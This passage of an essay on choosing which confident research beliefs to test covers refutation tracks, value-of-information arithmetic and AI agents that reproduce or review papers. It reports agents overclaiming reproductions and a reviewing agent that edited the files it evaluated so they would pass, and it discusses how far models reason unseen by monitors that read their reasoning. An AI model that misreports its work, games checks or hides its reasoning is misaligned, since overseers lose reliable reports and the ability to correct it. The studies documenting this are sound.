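A third objection is that refutations can be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues describe one that declared a defence for image classifiers ineffective, but its authors later found errors in their own experiments and revised the claim. In Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), a public challenge with a prize for the best falsification, people used coding agents to check conference papers of their choice. Abid's summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 23% of the papers examined had at least one falsified or contested claim. But independent teams reached conflicting results on 242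 papers, and reviewers later disproved some of the supposed falsifications. This is a good argument for reviewing refutations properly, which would happen in an official track but not on social media.

The proposal would do less about missing confirmations. Its criteria favour critiques that change widely held beliefs, so the track would have no place for a careful test that confirmed an obvious belief. Researchers could correct more errors through the track and still not know how common errors are.

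### Existing venues and the position in late 2026

Other areas of computer science already publish both kinds of result. ICPC's *Call for Papers* for 2027 describes a track for replications and negative results in software engineering, where researchers who developed a successful method can also report their failed attempts. SANER, another software engineering conference, has a similar track. ECIR's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, for research on search engines and related systems, doesn't require the reproduction to succeed, but it excludes teams reproducing their own work.

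In machine learning, the main venue has been the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as an invitation to reproduce published papers. Since 2023 its papers have appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). NeurIPS made the challenge an official track for its 2026 conference.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* appears to be the closest any major machine learning conference has come to adopting the proposal. It is better than the proposal in one respect, because it welcomes confirmations, partial replications and failures, as well as studies of whether a claim extends to new settings. But the conference calls the track an experiment, TMLR must accept each paper first, and the papers don't become part of the NeurIPS proceedings. The call also doesn't offer the link to the criticized paper or the formal reply from its authors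 that Schaeffer and colleagues wanted.

NeurIPS also broadened its datasets track in 2026 to cover evaluation as a subject of study. The track accepts negative results, critical analyses and reproductions of earlier evaluations, so it would suit a study of test-set reuse or contamination. But NeurIPS requires negative results to offer new insights, which may be difficult for a study that confirms what researchers already believed.

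A more basic limitation is that the reproducibility track excludes most obvious beliefs. Submissions must concern papers published in 2025 or later, and a claim usually takes longer than that to become so obvious that researchers no longer think of testing it. A new study of the 2015 explanation of batch normalization, for example, would not qualify.

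## How to choose which confident beliefs to test

Conferences offer little reward for checking an old belief, so a research team usually has to justify a test by how much it helps the team's own plans. Decision theorists measure this by the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decision-maker learns a fact first.

### The value of a test

Suppose a team is about to start a project that makes sense only if a belief is true. The team is confident enough to go ahead without testing the belief, but would change its plan if a test rejected it. Let p be the team's confidence in the belief, s the chance that the test rejects the belief if it is false, and f the chance that the test rejects it if it is true.

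| | The belief passes | The belief fails |
|---|---|---|
| The belief is true | Probability p(1 − f): nothing changes | Probability pf: the team gives up a good plan and loses G |
| The belief is false | Probability (1 − p)(1 − s): nothing changes | Probability (1 − p)s: the team avoids a loss of L |

A pass leaves the plan as it was, so only failures bring any benefit or harm. Adding these up and subtracting the cost of the test, c, gives its value:

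V = (1 − p)sL − pfG − c.

Suppose the project would waste $1,000,000 if the belief were false, and giving up a true belief would cost $200,000. The test costs $20,000, exposes 80% of false beliefs and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones.

| Confidence in the belief | Expected loss avoided | Expected loss from dropping a true belief | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $120,000 | $8,500 | $91,500 |
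| 90% | $80,000 | $9,000 | $51,000 |
| 95% | $40,000 | $9,500 | $10,500 |
| 96.3% | $29,600 | $9,600 | about $0 |
| 99% | $8,000 | $9,900 | −$21,900 |

A team that is 95% sure should run the test, though the margin is small. If the test caught only half of false beliefs, its value would fall to −$4,500. At this level of confidence, the test has to catch at least 59% of false beliefs to be worth $20,000.

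Calibration matters even more. If only 85% of the beliefs that the team holds with 95% confidence are true, the test is worth $91,500, almost nine times the team's estimate. Nobody seems to have measured how often machine learning researchers are right when they are 95% sure.

### When a failed test should change the plan

A belief held with 95% confidence is still 54% likely to be true after a failed test. The chance that it is true and fails is 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%, and the chance that it is false and fails is 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. The team should still change the plan, because following a false belief is five times as harmful as dropping a true one.

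At 99% confidence, the belief is still 86% likely to be true after a failed test. Changing the plan would then lose more than it saves ($9,900 against $8,000, averaged over all possible results). The team should keep its plan whatever the result, so the test has no benefit and its value is −$20,000, the cost of running it. The table's −$21,900 applies to a team that runs the test and mistakenly changes its plan after a failure. In this example, the team should change its plan after a failure only if it was less than 98.8% confident beforehand.

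The formula also has a lower limit of 83.3% confidence. Below that, the team shouldn't rely on the belief without testing it, because the expected loss from following it, (1 − p)L, is greater than the expected loss from dropping it, pG. At 50%, the formula values the test at $375,000, but only because it assumes the team would otherwise follow the belief. A pass would raise confidence only to 82.6%, too little to justify the project, so the test would waste money.

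### Free evidence

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967. As Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains, Good showed that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of someone who will respond to it by choosing the best action. Let u(a, r) be the contribution to expected utility from taking action a when the result is r. Then

Σᵣ maxₐ u(a, r) ≥ maxₐ Σᵣ u(a, r).

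On the left, the person sees the result and then picks the best action for it. On the right, they pick one action before seeing the result. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who has seen the result can still take the action they would have picked without it. The two sides are equal when the same action is best whatever the result. In the example, a free version of the test would therefore be worth $30,500 at 95% confidence and nothing at 99%.

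Good's theorem doesn't cover teams that respond badly to test results. A team that is 99% confident but changes its plan after any failure loses $1,900 on average, even if the test is free. Before running a test, a team should therefore work out whether a failure would justify changing the plan.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why people should prefer probabilities based on more of the evidence they have. One objection was that the theorem covers only new observations, but Good replied that consulting a record is also an observation. A research team therefore has a reason to search for earlier results before running an experiment, since somebody may have already tested the belief.

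Good had several predecessors. Torsell describes an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a proof by L. J. Savage from 1954, and a 1931 paper in which the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson made a closely related argument about repeated bets.

### Choosing among several beliefs

A programme that depends on dozens of beliefs can't afford to test them all. Psychologists faced a similar choice after well-known findings in their field failed to replicate. Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2021), in *Deciding What to Replicate*, proposed ranking claims by their replication value. If K is the importance of knowing whether a claim is true and U is the uncertainty about it, on a scale from 0 to 1, they take the claim's expected utility to be K(1 − U). Removing all the uncertainty would raise this to K, so the largest possible gain is

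replication value = K × U.

*Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size* (Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens, 2025) defines uncertainty as the probability of being wrong about the claim. For a team relying on a belief, K is then the loss L and U is 1 − p, so replication value is (1 − p)L. This equals V for a free test with no errors.

This lets a team reject some tests without estimating s or f. At 95% confidence and with $1,000,000 at stake, no test can be worth more than $50,000. At the same confidence, a trial that cost $1.9 million, like the biology trial, would need at least $38 million at stake to be worth running.

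Replication value is less useful for choosing between tests that differ in quality or cost. Isager and colleagues point out that repeating a badly designed study may not reduce uncertainty at all, however important the claim is. For example, rerunning an optimizer comparison with the same untuned baseline would repeat the original error. They also note that a team choosing between replicating one expensive study and two cheaper ones should replicate the two if all three claims have equal replication value. They reviewed 85 replication reports, and in 68 of them the researchers explained why they had chosen the study. The researchers cited the value of the topic in 52 of these 68 reports, uncertainty in 51, and low cost or feasibility in only four.

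Their model only ranks candidates for replication and can't show whether a replication would be more useful than a new study. Because V is an amount of money, a team can compare it with the value of what the same budget might achieve elsewhere, although their estimate of that value may be little more than a guess.

The 2025 paper estimates importance from citations per year and uncertainty from sample size. It divides citations by each study's age because a replication can improve only future decisions. A nine-year-old study with 90 citations and a three-year-old study with 30 both average ten citations a year, so they may influence the same number of future decisions.

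These measures work poorly for obvious beliefs. A belief that nobody has tested has no sample size, and researchers often stop citing a source for what they think everyone knows. Citations can mislead even for ordinary findings. FORRT's *Choosing the Target Study* notes that researchers may cite a paper as a negative example. Isager and colleagues don't recommend their measure without further validation. A programme could instead count how many of its projects it would change if the belief were false.

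Researchers who test only the beliefs with the highest V also can't estimate how many obvious beliefs are false, because that requires a random sample. A large programme could spend most of its budget on the tests with the highest V and a small part on testing beliefs drawn at random. The random tests would show how well calibrated the programme's researchers are, which would improve the estimates of p for all the other beliefs.

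### What the formula leaves out

A team rarely knows p precisely, but because V is linear in p, it can use the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a researcher feels 99% sure but thinks it equally likely that beliefs of this kind are true only 85% of the time. The average is 92%, and the test is worth $34,800. Some doubt about one's calibration can therefore justify a test that would be worthless if the 99% were accurate.

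Some people give only a range, such as 85% to 99%, and won't say how likely each value in it is. The test is then worth anything from −$20,000 to $91,500, and the formula doesn't settle whether to run it. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem fails under the plausible decision theories for such imprecise beliefs. A record of past forecasts would help more than further argument, because it could narrow the range.

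The formula also includes only the team's own gains and losses. At 97% confidence, the test in the example is worth −$5,700, so no team would run it alone. But if three teams depend on the belief and all would act on the result, the combined value is 3 × ($24,000 − $9,700) − $20,000 = $22,900. A funder that supports all three should pay for the test.

Prominent errors can affect far more than three teams. Schaeffer and colleagues argue in their proposal for a refutations track that flawed papers divert resources and waste the time of researchers who build on them, and that prizes make this worse. They give the example of *Privacy for Free*, which won an outstanding paper award at ICML in 2022 and which other researchers publicly contested. A mistaken refutation would also do more harm if many teams believed it, so the calculation also multiplies the loss from dropping a true belief.

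Beliefs about future systems are the hardest to handle. Suppose a safety team believes that a way of monitoring today's models will still work on much more capable ones. The method might work today and fail later, or fail today and work on a better model, so s is close to f in the formula. When the two are equal, the result carries no information about the belief, and a test isn't worth even a little effort, however much is at stake.

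The team can test a narrower belief, such as whether the method has kept working over several generations of models. How much this helps depends on whether future systems will resemble current ones, which Yudkowsky and Steinhardt disagreed about. If no useful test exists, the team can still reduce L by choosing a plan that would do less damage if the belief were false, such as one with a second safeguard that doesn't depend on that belief.

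### A procedure for a research programme

A team can start by listing the beliefs its plan depends on and noting what it would do differently if each one were false. It can then remove any belief that wouldn't change what it does. For instance, a team that wants to train a reasoning model with a new kind of reward depends on several beliefs that turned out to be false in earlier cases: that the model learns from the information in the reward, that the baseline is well tuned, that the test questions were not in the training data, and that a gain in one model family will appear in another.

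Each member should then write down a probability for each belief, before any discussion or testing. They should also forecast the test's result twice, once assuming the belief is true and once assuming it is false. These two forecasts give estimates of f and s. If they are nearly the same, the test can't help the team judge the belief. Trying the test on a case with a known answer gives a better estimate of s than intuition does.

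The forecasts can't replace the tests, because neither experts nor AI models have predicted results reliably enough, but they build a record of the team's calibration. With the error rates in the example, a well-calibrated team that tests 20 beliefs held at 95% confidence should see one or two fail. It would see five or more fail only about 3% of the time, so that many failures would suggest overconfidence.

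Next, the team should look for the cheapest test that could change the plan. For the new reward, a day-long run with random rewards on eight processors would cost less than $400 at $2 per processor-hour, plus staff time, and could save months of work on a reward that does nothing. But a cheap test must resemble the conditions that matter. For example, checking autoencoder label scores only on a tiny model was falsely reassuring.

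Finally, the team should decide in advance what will count as failure and how it will respond. For the new reward, the team might agree to drop the idea unless the reward beats random rewards by at least three points, averaged over five seeds, in each of two model families. It should also define an inconclusive result, such as scores that vary enough between seeds that they could hide a three-point gain. Without such a rule, people can explain away almost any result, for example by redefining a concept, as some supporters of internal covariate shift did.

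Researchers tend to look for bugs when a result disappoints them and stop looking when it pleases them. A team that plans to check its code for two days after a failure should therefore add a rule to check it for two days after a pass as well.

The team might also want to repeat a failed test before giving up a project. After one failure at 95% confidence, a second, independent test would be worth about $11,700 before subtracting its cost, so it would be worth running for $1,000 but not for another $20,000. Two runs that share a bug are not independent and would probably fail together.

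### How AI agents change the cost

AI agents can install software, run experiments and compare results, so they could greatly reduce the effort many tests require. *RECLAIM*, the September 2026 benchmark of 100 NeurIPS papers, provides some of the best evidence so far on how useful agents are for this work. Salunkhe and colleagues followed two of the steps above. For each paper, they picked the experiment that needed the fewest resources but would still establish the central claim, and they fixed the target number and success criterion before any agent started.

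| What the paper's authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The average run cost $12.21 in computing and model use. Only 73 of 400 attempts succeeded, so each confirmed reproduction cost $66. These figures exclude the cost of building the benchmark and checking its tasks.

A larger computing budget would probably not have helped much, since failed attempts used on average only 29% of their budget. The most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 46, the agent ran the wrong experiment. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the results don't show what the strongest agents of 2026 can do.

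A low c doesn't make up for a high f. Even when given the code, data and weights, the best agent failed on 59% of the papers. If nearly all of those papers' claims are true, f is close to 0.59. In the worked example at 95% confidence, changing the plan whenever the agent failed would on average lose about $112,000 by dropping true beliefs and save at most $50,000. A team should therefore not abandon a plan just because an agent of this kind couldn't reproduce a result.

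Such an agent could still help the team decide when to run a better test. Suppose the team accepts the belief if the agent confirms it and otherwise runs the $20,000 test. If the agent confirms 41% of true claims and 5% of false ones, the team needs the expensive test only 61% of the time, and the value of the whole procedure rises from $10,500 to about $20,200. But if the agent wrongly confirms half of all false claims, the value falls to about $2,700, and the team would do better without the agent.

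The rate of false confirmations therefore matters a great deal, and agents' own reports are a poor guide to it. The agents in *RECLAIM* claimed 128 successes, but a separate AI auditor confirmed only 73 from logs and saved outputs. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43 successes and had 10 confirmed. The strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) also reports that a prompt alone doesn't reliably make an agent check whether its evidence supports the claim, and its workflow makes the agent record evidence for each claim separately.

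Costs also depend on how much of a paper one checks. For the ICML papers that the company SAI audited, 机器之心 gives a median cost of about $8,900 for a full reproduction, and more than $100,000 for 17 of them. *RECLAIM* needed only one result from each paper and excluded experiments that would take more than 96 hours on one high-end processor.

### Agents as reviewers

Agents may be better at finding faults in a study than at reproducing it from scratch. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called MechEvalAgent on 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people. MechEvalAgent read each report, ran the code, and checked whether the conclusions followed and whether the findings held in new settings.

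More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check, such as whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A missing package or a broken file was enough to fail a check, and a project passed a check only if it passed in all three of the agent's runs, so these rates don't mean that nearly all the findings were false.

Some of the faults were serious. One project claimed to have found the part of a model that handles unanswerable questions, but removing that part had only 0.73 times the effect of removing a random one. Another concluded that its results "strongly" supported its hypothesis, although the circuit it identified retained −4.2% of the model's performance.

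MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, and 51 they had missed. It took less than 30 minutes for most AI-generated projects and around an hour for human-written ones, while human reviewers took 2.2 hours on average. When Bai and colleagues stopped it from running the code, or from seeing the code at all, its agreement with the reviewers fell from above 80% to about 45%. The reviewers were three of the paper's own authors, and only one examined each project, so the count of extra problems needs independent confirmation.

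In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the files it was supposed to evaluate so that they would pass, though its instructions forbade this. Such an agent has a lower s in the formula because it hides some of the errors it should expose. Bai and colleagues restricted the agent's access to the files and tracked every change.

Automated reviewers are improving fast, at least in economics. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors AI models detect in papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found about 30%. In July 2026, the best model found 99% in the part of the benchmark where each paper has one error, and the price of finding half the errors had fallen about 90-fold in a year.

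Finding more errors helps only if the errors matter. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an automated workflow on the published code and data of 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them. 程 describes a similar checker for AI papers. It flagged at least one objective error in 99.2% of the papers, but it flagged an error that might affect how readers interpret the results in only about 31% of the NeurIPS papers. A team that treated every flag as a failed test would reject most of the economics articles and almost all of the AI papers.

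The economics workflow also affects c more directly. In 496 articles, it made a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy. If agents can do the same for machine learning experiments, repeating a test with more seeds will take less time, and the extra seeds would raise s and lower f as well.

None of these systems chooses which belief to test. They start from a paper's claims, but often no paper states an obvious belief as its claim. An agent could have run the random-reward experiment, but somebody first had to doubt that the rewards caused the improvement.

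### Safety experiments that came late

Researchers sometimes leave even easy tests undone for a long time. The essay *Someone should do the obvious experiments and replications* makes this complaint about AI safety, citing three experiments by Ryan Greenblatt, a leading researcher in the field. All three concern how much a language model can work out without writing down its reasoning. This matters for safety because people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning can't see the reasoning it doesn't write down.

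Two of the experiments retested well-known negative results on newer models. Earlier models had gained nothing from filler tokens, meaningless text that gives a model more computation before it answers. They had also struggled to answer two-hop questions, which require finding one fact and using it to find another, without writing out the steps. Greenblatt found that recent models could benefit from filler tokens and could answer two-hop and even three-hop questions without written steps. The third experiment measured how long a task models can complete without written reasoning.

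The essay argues that these experiments needed little specialized skill and that a beginner should have run them earlier, although its author does not know how many hours or how much computing they took. In the formula, c was probably small and L could have been large, since a monitoring plan might rely on models being unable to reason silently.

The essay calls the experiments obvious "in hindsight", and it picks three that gave interesting results. In the discussion below it, the author concedes that Greenblatt may have chosen well and that most replications might confirm the old finding. It is also unclear how much earlier the experiments could have succeeded, since the old results may have been correct for the models of their time. For beliefs about what models can't do, repeating a cheap test whenever a much stronger model appears is a better policy than running one early test, because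 p falls with each new generation even if nobody has made a mistake.

Commenters disagreed about why such work goes undone. One who had been involved in hiring said they would not have counted a replication as strong evidence of research skill. Another thought several projects like these would really help someone get hired, and a third estimated that a strong participant in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, could complete two to five during the programme. Money may not be the main obstacle, since the essay's author thought funding could probably be found, and Daniel Kokotajlo had earlier said he would probably give at least $100,000 to an organization that replicated important safety papers.

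One commenter suggested such an organization automate the work with coding agents, but guessed that the models of the time were not yet good enough to run Greenblatt's experiments alone. Another commenter was about to send out a funding proposal for a similar project, and the University of Chicago was expected to administer the money.
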